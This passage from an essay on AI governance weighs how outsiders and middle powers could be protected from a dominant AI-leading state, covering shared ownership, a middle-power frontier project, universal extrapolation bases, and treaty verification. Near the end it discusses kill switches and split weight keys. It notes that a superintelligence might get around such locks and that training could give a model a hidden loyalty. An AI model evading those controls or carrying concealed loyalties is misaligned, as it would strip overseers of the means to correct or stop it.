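Shares can also carry very different numbers of votes. In an example that Bostrom says is only illustrative, shares carry one, ten or a thousand votes, and the founders might hold some of the thousand-vote shares. If the founders' thousand-vote shares made up 1 percent of all shares, and everybody else's shares carried one vote each, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom would like votes and profits to be widely distributed, but the structure does not ensure it.

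The proposal's main advantage is that it gives influential people inside the leading country a reason to defend outsiders' rights. An American senator with no interest in French investors may still object if the government seizes a company that her constituents' pensions are invested in. A president would also find it harder to control a company with its own shareholders and lawyers than a government laboratory, so investment could preserve some balance of power at home. Investors can also sell their shares, although the company's AI would still affect them.

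A government can cut foreigners off from AI without touching their shares. If a French pension fund had owned stock in Anthropic in June 2026, it would have kept the stock while French scientists lost access to Fable 5. Bostrom expects that a host government may restrict foreign sales on security grounds and that rivals may keep building their own systems as a result. He replies that rivals would have even stronger reasons to build their own if the United States ran a Manhattan Project for AGI, or if one private company owned it. That is a fair reply if those are the alternatives, but in making it he concedes that ownership protects profits better than it protects access.

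### What middle powers could do for themselves

All three plans depend on the leader's cooperation. Countries such as Canada and Japan could instead try to build a frontier system of their own. Anton Leicht works out what this would take in *The Moonshot*, an essay from the week of the Fable 5 shutdown. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely to join at short notice. Britain, Japan and South Korea have more to lose from a quarrel with Washington, but could join later.

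He puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, with wide margins of error. More than half would pay for about 3 million of the latest AI chips and the data centres to house them. Another $25 billion or so would buy the useful parts of existing companies, such as Mistral in France. The first three members could afford it, since $125 billion a year is about half a percent of their combined output. A single company would do the research, and each government would appoint a senior official to deal with it.

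The chips are an obvious weakness, because American export controls could stop the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell generation or anything similar. Leicht also worries that members would defect. The United States could offer one of them a large data centre investment and an exemption from export controls, and he doubts that Britain, for instance, would refuse. He proposes that members irrevocably hand over most of their money and equipment at the start. He expects some readers to treat the essay as a plan and others as proof that it would never work.

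If the project succeeded, it would do more for the balance of power than any guarantee, because its members would have their own system. But it might come too late. If states sabotage rivals' attempts to build superintelligence, as the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction predicts, a newcomer with fewer weapons would be the easiest target.

Most advice to middle powers is more modest. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that a country specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align with one of the superpowers, share capacity with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Chatham House says no middle power can compete with American and Chinese spending, and Brookings likewise advises against trying to match either country in everything or become self-sufficient.

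The strategies protect different things. Specialising gives a country something to withhold, as the Netherlands has with ASML. Energy may become the best source of leverage, since Chatham House thinks it could plausibly be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030, even in the United States. Hedging preserves the customer's form of exit, because a ministry that already uses two suppliers can drop one. Sharing lets several small countries bargain as one larger one. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recommends partnerships of this kind between countries with complementary strengths. Aligning may secure access to the best models, but it gives a country little protection from the superpower it aligns with.

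These strategies are the easiest to begin because most of them don't need a superpower's agreement. They work as long as the leading countries still need foreign equipment or energy and there is more than one supplier. If one country could make everything it needed and outgrew the rest, specialists would lose their leverage and hedgers would have no alternative system worth buying. Middle powers would do best to use their leverage early to obtain something that will outlast it.

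### An AI that serves everyone

A different way to protect outsiders would be to build their interests into the AI. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation base, the people whose idealized values the AI serves, to include all living humans. He wanted to keep a few programmers from hijacking humanity's future and to avoid giving people a reason to fight over who writes the AI's first instructions. If the base included only one nation, every other nation would have a reason to sabotage the project or finish first. Including everyone makes it matter less who builds the AI, so rivals can take the time to be careful.

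Similarly, Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that someone from the Afghan Taliban and someone from the Swedish Humanist Association could both accept a universal base, because each expects that people who knew more and thought more clearly would come to share his view. Neither would have to accept the other's present values. This is attractive, but it depends on both trusting the AI to do the extrapolation honestly.

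Even "all living humans" leaves hard cases. Bostrom considered embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, future generations, animals and digital minds. One answer is to start with living adults and let their idealized wishes decide how much weight the others get. Goodin discusses a similar difficulty for elections, since people who do not yet exist cannot vote, however widely a country extends the franchise. He concludes that democracies must therefore protect future people by limiting what present majorities may do, perhaps with a commissioner who can bring complaints on their behalf.

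Another objection is that giving everyone equal weight may produce results that some people find terrible. About 35 percent of living humans are Indian or Chinese. American voters who had paid for the system might ask why their idealized values should count for about 4 percent of the total. If they thought most of humanity would remain intolerant even after reflection, they would have a moral reason to object as well as a selfish one. Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should hold back where people's wishes diverge reduces this risk, but an AI that often held back might do little good.

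The deepest objection is that a place in the extrapolation base gives nobody any power. Voters in Portugal can throw out their government without giving their reasons, but they could not check the AI's prediction of what they would want if they were wiser, or dismiss the AI if they disagreed. Being in the base would give them none of the four protections. It is meant to make those protections unnecessary, so they would be in serious trouble if it failed.

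A cruder version is feasible sooner. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project's members would constrain the AI's basic instructions, for instance to prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. The project could publish such a rule, and foreigners could at least point to it when the AI broke it. The builders could adopt the rule without anyone else's consent, but they could also remove it that way unless other countries already had a vote on the instructions.

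### An AI that stops at the border

A country could also build an AI to serve only its own citizens and forbid it to exercise authority abroad. This would apply Saunders's principle to the AI and, in Miller's terms, match the domain to the constituency. A Belgian AI would serve Belgians and have no authority over the Dutch. Other countries could build their own, so limited reach and the existence of many states would both survive. The builder's government would have to agree, and it might find this easier than sharing control with foreigners.

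Even if an AI's authority stops at a border, its effects can continue across it. The Belgian AI might design better factories that bankrupt Dutch companies. A rule against affecting foreigners at all would forbid nearly everything useful, including cheaper exports. A rule against injuring them is more reasonable, but the Belgian government would decide what counted as injury. National defence raises the same difficulty, since an AI that may stop attacks from abroad must be able to act abroad, and its government would decide what counted as an attack.

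Even if a country's AI obeyed the rule perfectly, the country might still come to dominate others. In Davidson's scenario, the leading country outgrows the rest of the world peacefully. Its AI could do nearly all of its work at home. Ten years later, the neighbours might find that their threats no longer mattered.

A national base would also not help people inside the border who keep losing votes. If the AI could act freely at home, it could enforce the majority's decisions on them far more thoroughly than any police force has. Such a country would need protections for its minorities and should continue to let people emigrate.

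### Why would a dominant state keep its word?

As with the steel tariffs, a government that cares only about its own voters will weigh what it gains by breaking a promise against the penalty it expects. The penalty that foreigners can impose shrinks as the leading country pulls ahead, so its promises are hardest to enforce when outsiders need them most. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea twenty years later. Ukraine probably could never have used the warheads, since Moscow controlled the launch codes, but it had traded a bargaining chip for a promise with no means of enforcement. A country that stopped training advanced AI in exchange for good standing would make a similar trade.

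Penalties can also come from inside the leading state. Its courts might enforce a treaty, and its voters or shareholders might punish a government that broke one. These people would remain after the leader had outgrown everyone else, which is the best argument for Bostrom's plan to spread shares among American and foreign elites. The argument depends on judges and voters still being able to restrain the leader's government. Even in a functioning democracy, the Sioux had to wait over a century for their court judgment.

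Verification would help with some promises. Inspectors could probably check a limit on training. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, a run of 10^27 operations would occupy 100,000 chips for nearly four months, and that many chips are hard to hide. The limit would have to fall as developers learned to do more with less computing power, and Forethought allows for changes to it. Checking what a finished model will do is much harder. A government can publish its AI's instructions, but nobody has a reliable way to prove that training has not also given the AI a hidden loyalty.

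Shared control of the hardware would give other countries a stronger guarantee than a promise. In Forethought's plan, half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and every founding member's leaders would have access to a kill switch for the data centres. The members would encrypt the model's weights and each hold a part, and it would take two-thirds of the founders to unlock them. Bostrom suggests a related scheme in which a data centre keeps running only while it receives signed messages from enough countries. With nine countries and a requirement of six messages, any four could shut it down together, but no single country could threaten the others with a shutdown.

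These locks have practical weaknesses. Engineers with physical control of an American data centre might remove a switch that wasn't built into the chips. A model ordinarily has to be decrypted to run, so splitting the weights protects the stored copy better than the working one. Once hospitals and power grids depended on the AI, a country that used its kill switch would also hurt its own people, so the leader might doubt that the country would use it. A superintelligence might find ways around the locks that their designers had missed. The locks would therefore be most dependable early, when they could deter a takeover that was still being planned.

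Willingness to sign also depends on timing. Suppose a government values dominating the world at 100, sharing control at 70, and being dominated at 0. If it expects somebody to dominate without an agreement, it will prefer to share as long as it thinks its own chance of winning is below 70 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a government that is sure of winning has little reason to agree to share control. The best time to reach an agreement is while the outcome is still uncertain and foreign suppliers still matter.

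A treaty signed in 2027 would be as easy to break in 2035 as a new one, so early agreements are more useful if they move things that are hard to take back, such as chips placed on foreign soil. Forethought advises the smaller democracies to form their own coalition before they approach Washington. That would improve their terms, and they could begin without waiting for proof that AGI was close.

### One ruler, a hundred million people or eight billion

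Most of these proposals leave most of humanity without a vote. Forethought argues that this matters less than it seems to. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal have roughly 760 million people, so including everyone would multiply the number represented by about eleven.

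The arithmetic is right, but it depends on counting in tenfold steps. By that measure, a king who shares power with nine friends makes as much progress as a project that expands from 800 million people to the whole world. If each newly represented person counts equally, going from a hundred million people to eight billion makes 79 times as much progress as going from one to a hundred million.

Forethought is mainly concerned with diversity of moral views, and its measure makes more sense for that. A hundred million people hold a great many outlooks, and adding more people brings fewer new ones. If one person in a million holds some unusual view, a random hundred million people would include about a hundred who hold it. But the citizens of nine rich countries are not a random sample of humanity. Almost none of them are subsistence farmers, and views common in Lagos or Dhaka may have few defenders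 among them.

Forethought also worries that including everybody would make authoritarian rule more likely. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 percent. This is a good reason to put strong checks in any worldwide body, but a weaker reason to keep people out, because those who want a strongman at home may be especially unlikely to want a foreign one ruling the world.

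The Congo is a rough test of what outsiders gain when an electorate that still excludes them replaces a single ruler. King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the territory from 1885 to 1908, and his agents used hostage-taking, mutilation and killing to force people to collect rubber. The population probably fell by millions, though estimates vary widely. In 1908 the Belgian parliament took the colony from him, and the worst of the rubber terror ended. The Congolese gained a great deal, which supports Forethought's claim that ending one-man rule matters most. But forced labour continued for decades, and they could not vote in a national election until 1960. Parliament had also acted under heavy pressure from Britain and the United States, and a project that dominated the world would have no foreign governments to press it.
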